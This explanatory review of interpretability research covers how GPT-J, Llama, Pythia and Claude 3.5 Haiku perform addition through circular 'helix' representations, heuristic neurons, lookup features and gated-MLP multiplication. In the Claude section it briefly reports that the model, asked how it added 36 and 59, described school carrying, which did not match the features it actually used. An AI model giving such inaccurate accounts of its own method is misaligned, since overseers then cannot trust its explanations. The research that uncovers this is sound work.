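Zhong and colleagues identified the Pizza by its dependence on a − b. After they isolated a circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. They then trained many networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary. As attention became more flexible, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher level of flexibility. By a strict standard, only about a third of the one-layer transformers had circular number vectors,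 as did around a tenth of those with two to four layers. The others had learned lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks added.

It also wasn't clear how the hundreds of neurons in a trained Pizza network together double an angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that each neuron mainly works at one frequency. It reads the midpoint along its own direction, at some angle φ, and writes its output at angle 2φ. The neurons' directions cover the circle roughly evenly. Neurons whose directions nearly match the midpoint's respond most strongly, so the combined output points at about twice the midpoint's angle.

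In mathematical terms, the neurons approximate an integral over a full turn:

∫ ReLU[cos(θ(a + b)/2 − φ)] · cos(θc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos θ(a + b − c)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The curve's value at the neuron's angle sets the height, and the size of the neuron's weights sets the width. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the rectangles' total area differed from the true integral by 3 to 5%.

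They also found that this network's logits fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, even though its neurons used the Pizza algorithm. A good fit to the Clock formula therefore doesn't establish that a network uses the Clock algorithm. Each neuron in this network also responded weakly at twice its main frequency, which compensated for the pairs that the Pizza algorithm handles badly. Zhong and colleagues had isolated one circle at a time, which would have removed most of this compensation.

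Some researchers doubt that the two algorithms are different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that all the groups share. The groups are approximate, since the periods need not divide the modulus. The researchers prove that, for circles with randomly chosen frequencies, the number of circles needed to separate the correct answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry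 and topology of representations*, argue from hundreds of trained circuits that networks with constant and ordinary attention implement the same algorithm through equivalent representations.

The disagreement is partly about how much detail an algorithm's description should include. Both the Clock and the Pizza start with two points on a circle and end with a score that peaks at a + b. They differ in how the neurons compute the score from the points, which is the hardest step to observe in a large model.

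### 37 + 45 on four circles

GPT-J does ordinary addition rather than modular addition, but the same steps work if the circles have suitable periods. The table shows the angles for 37 and 45 added together on each circle of the helix.

| Period T | Angle of 37 | Angle of 45 | Total | Numbers from 0 to 99 at that angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | all even numbers |
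| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, … 82, 87, 92, 97 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | 2, 12, 22, … 82, 92 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 162° | 295.2° | 82 |

The identities give the same result from the coordinates. On the T = 10 circle, 37 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 45 is at (−1, 0). The new cosine is (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31, and the new sine is (−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95. This is the point at 72°, which represents numbers ending in 2.

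The T = 100 circle could identify 82 among the numbers below 100 if it were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 82 into 81 or 83. The next table shows how the other circles help. Each cell gives cos(2π(82 − c)/T) for a candidate answer c, and the last column adds the four scores with equal weights.

| Candidate c | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
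| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 82 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 81 or 83 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 80 or 84 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 77 or 87 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 72 or 92 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 182 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circles of period 2 and 5 make near misses much less likely, even though a number's last digit already determines whether it is even and what remainder it leaves after division by 5. With all four circles, 82 beats 81 by 2.88, compared with 0.19 with only the circles of period 10 and 100.

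The candidates below 100 that score closest to 82 are 72 and 92, which coincide with it on three of the four circles. The candidate 182 coincides with it on all four and gets the same score. Sums of two numbers below 100 can reach 198, so GPT-J needs something besides the circles to choose between 82 and 182. The linear term could distinguish them, since it is 82 for one and 182 for the other.

### GPT-J's circuit, from the numbers to the answer

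Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for these steps in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. They first tested whether the sum has its own helix. As they had done for 37, they replaced a vector with values from a fitted formula, this time at the last token, just before the answer. At some layers, helix(a + b), with its nine functions, restored the right answer better than the first 27 principal components of the real vectors did. These nine functions, with the same periods as before, capture most of what the model uses. That is more informative than the presence of a + b, because any model that adds correctly must have some trace of the sum by its final layers.

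They then used two kinds of patching to trace where this helix comes from. Activation patching measures a component's total effect on the answer, including its influence through later components. Path patching measures only its direct effect on the answer's logit. A component with a large total effect and a small direct one mostly provides information that later layers use.

**Attention heads.** On addition problems, patching the 20 most important of GPT-J's 448 attention heads gave 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 copy the helices for a and b to the last token, and nine of those eleven are in layers 9 to 14. Five others near the end of the model, mostly in layers 24 to 26, take the helix for a + b from the last token and raise the answer's logit. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both and may help to form the sum.

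To test these roles, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced each head's output with the helices that its role called for. They also let the early heads affect only later components and the late heads affect only the logits. The simplified heads kept almost 80% of the effect of the 20 real ones. When they also assigned the four mixed heads to one role or the other, the simplified heads kept 70%.

The MLP layers influence the answer more than the attention heads do. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs (layers 14 to 27 except 15, 24 and 25) gave 95% of the effect of patching them all. From layer 14 to layer 18, helix(a + b) described the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect was indirect. From layer 19 on, it described the outputs less well, and more of the effect was direct. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into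 an answer.

An MLP's output does not reveal how it uses its inputs, so they also examined the inputs to individual neurons. GPT-J has too many neurons to patch one by one, so they estimated each neuron's effect from gradients. They kept the top 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and fixed the others at their average values. GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts.

The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with a, b and a + b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each input as a sum of waves with those periods plus linear terms:

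input = Σ [k · t + Σ m · cos(2π(t − d)/T)]

The outer sum covers t = a, b and a + b, and the inner sum covers the four periods. The constants k, m and d are fitted separately for each term, which gives 27 numbers per neuron. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, the model reached about 75% of its original performance.

The fits also support the division at layer 19. The neurons' inputs depend mainly on a and b separately before that layer and mainly on a + b after it, when the neurons also write more directly to the logits.

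### What happens between the two helices

This evidence covers the beginning and end of the addition much better than the middle. In GPT-J, the helices for a and b reach the last token, and a helix for a + b appears a few layers later. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs in between use the angle-sum identities, but they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines. They note that Nanda and colleagues could not fully isolate it either, even in a one-layer network.

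Without that step, it is hard to say whether GPT-J uses the Clock or the Pizza. Both would turn two circular representations into one for the sum, and Yip and colleagues' network shows that Clock-like outputs aren't enough to tell them apart. In the small networks, the Pizza was more common when attention played a smaller part. GPT-J's attention heads mostly move the helices, while its MLPs do most of the combining. This hints at the Pizza, but only weakly, because GPT-J differs from a one-layer network in so many ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark also point out that the Clock could be one of several methods that a language model uses together. The evidence better supports the claim that GPT-J adds by building a helix for the sum, whatever arithmetic its neurons use to do so.

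There is less evidence from the other two models. In Pythia-6.9B, helix(a + b) also fits the last token well. In Llama-3.1-8B it fits considerably worse, although the model uses a helix for the number a and gets 98% of the sums right. Llama has gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of neuron values, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this may favour other methods of addition, but they did not investigate further. Other researchers have described Llama's arithmetic as a collection of heuristics, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) later traced much of its addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Models that receive each digit as a separate token, such as Gemma-2-9B, must also combine the digits somehow.

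### Errors of ten

More than half of GPT-J's wrong answers are numbers. Of these, 45.7% are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are exactly 10 too high. Adding on circles makes such errors likely. In the example above, 72 and 92 score within 5% of the right answer, while 81 and 83 score much lower.

Failing to carry is unlikely to explain most of GPT-J's addition errors. Someone who adds 37 and 45 by hand and forgets to carry the 1 gets 72 instead of 82. If GPT-J made this mistake, its answers should be 10 too low mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of this kind and rejected the explanation, though their test could have missed a small effect. Failing to carry also can't easily explain the answers that are 10 too high.

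They attribute GPT-J's errors to the last stage, where it turns the helix for the sum into logits. Across all the sums, the strongest period in the logits was most often 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also get high scores. The logits also tend to fall slightly as the candidate answers get larger. Subhash Kantamneni's blog post suggests that this bias toward small numbers is why answers are more often too low than too high, and why GPT-J does worst when a and b are large. This last stage is not fully understood. The neurons that write most directly to the logits raise and lower the candidates' scores periodically, but in patterns too complicated for simple sine waves to describe.

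Errors look different in other settings. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a model of addition with around ten digits in which answers tend to be off by 1 because noise pushes an internal signal for the carry across the boundary between two digits.

A noisy line would also be expected to produce errors of 1, and the line that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's numbers was too imprecise for exact addition. They conjecture that the circles act as a built-in error-correcting code, and compare GPT-J to people who add with decimal digits rather than a slide rule. They call the test behind this idea preliminary. It used a single line through the first layer's output and doesn't explain why training produced circles.

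## Addition described as heuristics and lookup tables

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the shape of GPT-J's number vectors and then looked for the components that use it. Other researchers have started from the neurons or dictionary features that affect the answer and then worked out what each one responds to. They describe addition as the combined effect of many simple rules, without mentioning a helix.

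### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general procedure, such as column addition, or recall answers from their training data. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and looked most closely at Llama-3-8B.

The researchers first patched each attention head and MLP layer with its activation from an unrelated problem to see which ones changed the answer. In Llama-3-8B, as in GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the two numbers to the last token, and the MLP layers do most of the remaining computation. A linear probe could read the answer at that token only from layer 16 onward, so they patched individual neurons in those layers. Keeping 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%, and fixing the others at their average values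 preserved most of the model's performance.

To see what these neurons do, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each one's activity for pairs of numbers up to 300 and checked which answers its output vector makes more likely. One neuron is active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the logit of 158, along with those of nearby numbers. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and mostly supply information to later layers. From the plots, the researchers defined five types of rule, which they call heuristics.

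| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | a number or the answer lies in an interval | answers from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | a number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | the first number is even |
| Digit pattern | certain digits match | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical numbers | both numbers are the same | 68 − 68, where the neuron favours 0 |
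| Several results | the answer is one of a small set (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

A program then compared every neuron with every rule. If a rule covered 1,000 problems, for example, the program took the 1,000 problems on which the neuron was most active and counted a match if the two lists overlapped by more than 60%. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one rule. This threshold is harder to reach by chance for narrow rules than for broad ones. Half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron with random activity would overlap by about 50% with a rule covering those problems. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the types reflect patterns that people find easy to recognise.

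The ablations are stronger evidence. When the researchers silenced all the neurons that matched one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They then chose the neurons to silence problem by problem, using only each problem's numbers and correct answer to find the relevant rules. Silencing these neurons lowered accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons with irrelevant rules. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

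The problems Llama-3-8B got wrong had slightly more matching neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, so its mistakes don't come from a shortage of rules. However, the matching neurons together raised the correct answer's logit slightly less on the problems it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many memorised rules that each make the right answer a little more likely, rather than a robust algorithm or a memory of individual sums. They accept that Zhou and colleagues' Fourier features exist but consider them only part of the mechanism. They also looked for an earlier method that the heuristics might have replaced during Pythia-6.9B's training, and found none. The heuristics developed gradually, and at the earliest checkpoint examined they already accounted for most of the model's accuracy. But that was the first checkpoint at which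 the model was good at arithmetic, so the analysis can't rule out a different method before then.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers reached a similar description using dictionary features instead of neurons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder that had 30 million features. A cross-layer transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but researchers train it to reproduce what the MLP layers compute. This lets them trace how features in one layer activate features in later ones. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the model, which they test by changing the features' activity in the model itself.

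For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. In the first, features for the approximate size of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call the features for particular pairs "lookup table features" because the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits.

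Together, the two paths give the answer. A last digit of 5 leaves candidates such as 85, 95 and 105, and an estimate of 92 is closest to 95. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. No separate carrying step is needed, because a rough total for 36 + 59 already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. The same features were active on that prompt as before, so its explanation did not match its method.

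The lookup features have a mathematical purpose. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and is active when the total is high enough. If the inputs describe the two numbers separately, the total has the form f(a) + g(b), where we can include the threshold in f so that the feature is active above zero. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every sum of 5, and was therefore active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Rearranging the terms gives

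[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

Both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. A feature for one specific pair doesn't have this problem, and later features can combine the pairs that have the same sum. The same problem is why the Clock algorithm needs products such as cos θa · cos θb.

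To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activity of one group of features at a time. Reversing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing the rough-size features left the last-digit path alone. These results are good evidence that the paths are separate. The exact wrong answers are harder to interpret. The 8 in 98 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but when the researchers reversed the "ends in 9" features, the model answered 91, which doesn't match the last digit of 6 + 6.

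### The same features outside explicit sums

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that contains no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical measurements, where one period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. They also found it in a column of costs that rise by a fixed amount.

In one example, the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is the volume number plus 1959, so the answer is 1995. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The feature therefore affects the answer in ordinary text too, although it's not known how the model determines that a citation calls for addition.

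The model can use the result of an addition as an intermediate step instead of outputting it. In "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push toward an answer of 9, but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication, and the model correctly gives 27. These are selected examples, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

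In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) repeated Nikankin and colleagues' search in Llama models, with the same problems written as equations, word problems and Python code. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in code or words but failed it as an equation, copying the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run fixed more than 97% of the addition and subtraction failures. Copying the activity of random neurons fixed almost none. The copied activity probably contains the answer already, so this mainly shows that the late layers produce answers the same way in each format.

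The rules were less consistent. For addition, only 54% of the shared neurons matched the same types of rule in all three formats, and for the other operations fewer than 25% did. A label such as "range" or "remainder" therefore describes a neuron only approximately, even when the neuron's importance is well established.

### How far the accounts conflict

A neuron that is active when a + b ends in 5 is consistent with both a heuristic and a circular representation of the sum. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a digit pattern, based on when it is active. Its input could still come from projecting the sum's period-10 circle onto the direction of 5. That input would be 1 for sums ending in 5, 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and lower for the rest. If the neuron is active only when its input exceeds 0.9, it responds to exactly the sums that end in 5.

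The ablations don't distinguish between the accounts either. Silencing a neuron that responds to points near 5 on the circle should mainly damage sums that end in 5, as the heuristic account also predicts. Finding a helix for a + b also doesn't rule out heuristics, because many neurons, each promoting answers with a particular ending, could together write a point on a circle, much as the neurons do in Yip and colleagues' small network.

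Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and they cite Nikankin and colleagues as claiming that models use heuristics in specific neurons rather than a definite algorithm. In their own neuron analysis, they in effect interpret the same kind of plot as waves in a, b and a + b instead of a list of rules. They suggest that the Clock may be one of several methods, so both accounts could be correct. Anthropic's researchers consider the helix results complementary to their own, since Claude's two paths also combine rough size with exact remainders. But they point out that some of Claude's important features, such as those for numbers that start with 9 or 95, don't fit a wave description.

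The accounts differ in some of their predictions. If a model uses a helix, the positions of some numbers should predict the positions of others, which a collection of unrelated rules would give no reason to expect. Kantamneni and Tegmark confirmed this prediction with integers they had left out of the fit. The helix account also predicts that neurons with the same period should work together on the same circle, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* found such groups in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

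The heuristic account allows for neurons that the four circles can't easily explain. A neuron that depended only on a period-100 circle and was active for answers from 150 to 180 would also be active from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. Nikankin and colleagues' subtraction neuron is active for only one of these ranges, so it must use something else, perhaps the linear term or a longer period. Their list of rules also includes remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, none of which is a period of GPT-J's helix. They dropped divisors that no neuron matched, which implies that some neurons matched these three, though not necessarily in addition.

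Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) give the most direct reply to the heuristic account in *Modular Arithmetic*. They argue that the heuristics are parts of an organised system that handles each digit separately. In Llama-3-8B, they looked for groups of neurons whose activity depends on the digits being added in one place, then copied one group's activity from one problem into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so copying the units group's activity from the second problem into the first should give 573. In addition problems, the model gave exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

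When Baeumel and colleagues examined the top neurons in these groups, they found many of the same heuristics, usually in the group the digit account predicts. A neuron for even answers was in the units group, and one for answers from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. They call this analysis preliminary. Their groups are also much less selective than Nikankin and colleagues' 200 neurons per layer. On average, about 60% of a layer's MLP neurons belonged to one of the groups.

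Baeumel and colleagues' test of carrying suggests that Llama-3-8B doesn't combine its results quite as Claude does. They copied the units group from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. Combining an estimate near 578 with a last digit of 2 should give 582, the nearest number ending in 2. In tests of this kind, the model's probabilities shifted mostly toward answers like 572, with the tens digit unchanged. Llama-3-8B therefore seems to determine the tens digit separately, and the researchers suspect that other components handle the carry.

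On this evidence, "bag" understates how organised the neurons are, but organisation alone doesn't make a general algorithm like column addition, which works for numbers of any length. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes training that improved a model's internal representation of remainders, but the model's accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits than it had trained on. This is limited support for the heuristic account, because a model can fail on longer numbers either by adding them wrongly or by representing them badly.

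## How Llama-3.1-8B adds months, weekdays and hours

Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B found that it answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does the addition with neurons that it also uses for ordinary sums. A model that already has the months on a circle could instead move half a turn from August, which would handle the wrap from December to January. Earlier experiments by Engels and colleagues, in 2024, had made this look likely.

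### Moving a day around its circle

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also represents days and months as circles, but it solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, so having a circular representation doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

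To test whether the two larger models use their circles, the researchers took the vectors at the token for the starting day and reduced them to five principal components. They then fitted a linear map from these components to an ideal circle on which each day is one seventh of a turn after the previous one. To change Monday to Thursday, for example, they set the vector's position on the circle to the ideal point for Thursday and replaced everything else in the vector with its average over all the prompts. Because they calculated the new point from the ideal circle, it carried no other information about Thursday.

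In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than copying the top five principal components. That comparison somewhat favours the circle, because the researchers left the rest of the vector unchanged when they copied the components, so other traces of Monday could still influence the answer. They also moved Mistral's vector to points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that the angle determines which day the model uses.

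These interventions are consistent with addition by rotation around the seven-day or twelve-month circle, and Engels and colleagues suggested that the models might use the Clock or Pizza algorithm. But the interventions changed the starting day before the addition began, so a model that used the circle only to identify the starting day, and then added in some other way, would have responded the same way.

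Their analysis of the last token, where the answer forms, gave a hint of this. They fitted the vectors there with simple functions of the problem, one after another, and looked at what remained. In Mistral, once they had removed everything that depended only on the starting day or only on the duration, the answers formed a clean seven-point circle. For Llama 3 8B's month problems, the fit needed a circle for the answer, a term for whether the answer was odd or even, and a separate term for each sum before wrapping. At layer 22, the terms for the unwrapped sums raised the explained variance from 81% to 91%. A model that only rotated around a twelve-month circle would not need to distinguish a sum of 2 from a sum of 14.

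### Wrapped sums are harder

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Sheridan Feucht, Tal Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) traces how Llama-3.1-8B adds months, weekdays and hours. The researchers asked the model for the month up to 24 months ahead, the weekday up to 14 days ahead and the hour up to 48 hours ahead. For comparison, they also asked it to add two numbers from 1 to 100. The model's accuracy depended heavily on whether the sum went past the end of the cycle.

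| Task | Accuracy without wrapping | Accuracy with wrapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

On a circle, adding four months is a third of a turn whether the starting month is January or November, so wrapping shouldn't make a problem harder. The drop suggests that the model represents the year with a beginning and an end. This isn't conclusive, because problems that wrap also involve longer durations on average, so the researchers needed to look inside the model.

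### Distributed alignment search

Their main tool was distributed alignment search, a method for finding variables that a network spreads over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, using as an example a tiny network that rotates its two inputs by 20°. Each neuron then contains a mixture of both inputs, so copying one neuron's value from another run doesn't copy a single input. If you first undo the rotation, each coordinate holds one input, so copying a coordinate copies just that input.

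In a large model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so the method learns it:

1. Write a simple program that solves the task, and choose one of its variables, such as the starting month.
2. Run the model on two prompts, for example "one month after July" and "three months after January".
3. At a chosen layer and token, rotate both vectors with the same matrix. Copy a few coordinates from the January vector into the July vector, then rotate the result back.
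4. Let the model finish the July prompt from the altered vector. If the copied coordinates hold the starting month, the answer should be one month after January, which is February. If they hold the duration, it should be October, and if they hold the result, April.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent over many pairs of prompts, without changing the model, so that the model gives the program's answer as often as possible. Then measure how often it does so on new pairs.

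Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs for each task and tested on 512 others. They looked at subspaces of up to 16 dimensions, out of 4,096, at the last token. The results changed sharply at the MLP in layer 18. The table gives the best scores for the starting value and the duration just before this MLP, and for the result just after it. For addition, the first two columns refer to the two numbers being added.

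| Task | Starting value, before | Duration, before | Result, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For the three calendar tasks, the model therefore holds the two inputs separately before the layer-18 MLP and has combined them afterwards. In ordinary addition, the two numbers are already harder to separate before the MLP. At the last token in layer 18, the researchers found circles with periods suited to ordinary numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, but no weekday or month circle.

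A high score in this kind of search can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues themselves found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, but it turned out to contain separate representations of the two words. The training can also exaggerate an effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared learned subspaces with copying the whole vector, which requires no training. With the usual training objective, which Feucht and colleagues also used, copying only the learned part often changed the output more than copying the whole vector. In one example, copying a single learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of copying the whole vector.

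This is possible because the rest of the vector can have an opposing effect, and optimizing for a large effect favours the parts that the rest counteracts. Tanyel and Ayvaz even found learned effects at places where copying the whole vector had no significant effect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes a related problem, in which changing a subspace activates a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended variable.

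In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the whole vector also transferred the answer from about layer 18 onward, so locating the result doesn't depend on a learned subspace. The evidence that the starting month is represented separately just before the MLP is weaker, because copying the whole vector at the last token couldn't isolate it.

### Moving a sum from one task to another

If the model finds the month six months after August by computing 8 + 6 = 14, it should be possible to move that 14 into an ordinary addition prompt. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the part of the vector that lies in the combined result subspaces of the two tasks. If they copied the result of "three months after November" into an addition prompt, the model should answer 14. At layer 18, the model gave the unwrapped sum more than 60% of the time. A position on a twelve-month circle couldn't produce this result, because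 2 and 14 would be the same point.

Some of the other answers were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. This "+100 echo" is expected from circles with base-10 periods, where 14 and 114 share the same position, as 82 and 182 did in the GPT-J example. A month question may not provide size information in the form that addition uses to choose between 14 and 114.

Copying also worked in the other direction. When the result of 5 + 9 was inserted into a month question, the model tended to answer February. It made more mistakes as the inserted sums grew, in much the same pattern as on ordinary month questions. This suggests that the later layers convert the inserted sum to a month in the usual way.

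The hour questions also show that the model adds first and then wraps the sum to the 24-hour clock. For example, ten hours after 18:00 is 04:00, but the unwrapped sum is 28. When the researchers copied results from hour questions into addition prompts at middle layers, they got unwrapped sums like 28, while copying from later layers gave wrapped hours like 4.

The weekday results are harder to interpret. With Monday numbered 1, the sums came out four higher than expected, as though Monday were 5. The researchers adjusted their predictions to match, and the patching then worked reasonably well in both directions. In a different experiment, the most consistent results came from treating Saturday as 0. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Choosing the numbering after seeing the results makes the weekday evidence weaker than the evidence from months and hours.

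### The 28 neurons

To find the neurons that do the adding, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each layer-18 neuron's output vector lies in the subspace for the result. They chose a cutoff by eye, which left 28 neurons for ordinary addition, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. The same cutoff gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these were among the 28.

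The researchers then set the 28 neurons to zero in one test, and in another kept them and set all the other neurons in the layer-18 MLP to zero. They left the rest of the model unchanged in both tests. For the calendar tasks, the table covers durations of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept in this MLP | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
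| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

Setting these neurons to zero gives stronger evidence than the subspace scores, because it involves no training that could inflate the effect. It also lowered accuracy on reworded questions, such as ones asking for the month of a birthday or the time of a flight. But accuracy stayed well above chance without these neurons, so other parts of the model must contribute to the answer.

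The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circle with the same period, and the groups' output vectors are perpendicular, so they don't interfere. The model doesn't use the neurons with longer periods for months and weekdays, which makes sense because the sums in those tasks are small.

### How a gate multiplies two inputs

GPT-J's neurons each take one dot product with their input, so they can only approximate the products that adding on a circle requires. Llama's neurons take two dot products, one with a set of "gate" weights g and one with a set of "up" weights u. For an input vector x, a neuron's activity is

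activity = f(g · x) × (u · x)

where f is a nonlinear function. If g reads the starting hour and u reads the duration, the neuron multiplies a function of one by a function of the other.

One neuron in the period-5 group works this way on hour questions. Its gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up weights respond when the duration leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron is therefore active when the model adds six hours to 15:00, where the sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. Other neurons in the group respond to other combinations.

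In an idealised version, the gate supplies a cosine of the first number and the up weights supply a cosine of the second, each shifted by some angle, p or q. Their product is

cos(θa − p) · cos(θb − q) = ½ cos(θ(a + b) − p − q) + ½ cos(θ(a − b) − p + q)

The first term depends on the sum of the two numbers, but the second depends on their difference, so a single neuron can't isolate the sum. If a group contains neurons with many different values of p and q, and each writes to the output circle at the angle p + q, the first terms add up to an arrow pointing at a + b and the second terms cancel. Real neurons can only approximate this, partly because f distorts the gate's cosine.

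Feucht and colleagues found that on the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one input with each of their two sets of weights. The others read both inputs with both sets. In ordinary addition, all 28 neurons mix the inputs this way, which fits the lower scores for separating the two numbers. The neurons' multiplication is therefore easier to see in "four hours after 18:00" than in "18 + 4 =".

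### 18 + 4 on separate circles

For "four hours after 18:00", the researchers plotted the neurons' outputs on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Each neuron's output is shown as an arrow, and the arrows in a group add up to an arrow that points approximately to the right answer on that group's circle.

| Period | Remainder of 18 | Remainder of 4 | Remainder of the sum | Angle of 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
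| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 7, which wraps to 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 12, which wraps to 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 22, which wraps to 2 | 36° |

The numbers 2 and 22 have the same position on all four circles. The longer periods can separate them. For example, on a circle of period 50, 2 is at 14.4° and 22 is at 158.4°.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a companion article by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares the circles to a residue number system, which represents a number by its remainders when divided by several fixed numbers. Such a system can add without carrying, because each remainder of the sum depends only on the matching remainders of the two numbers. For 6 + 8, the period-5 circle adds 1 and 3 to get 4, and the period-10 circle adds 6 and 8 and wraps 14 to 4.

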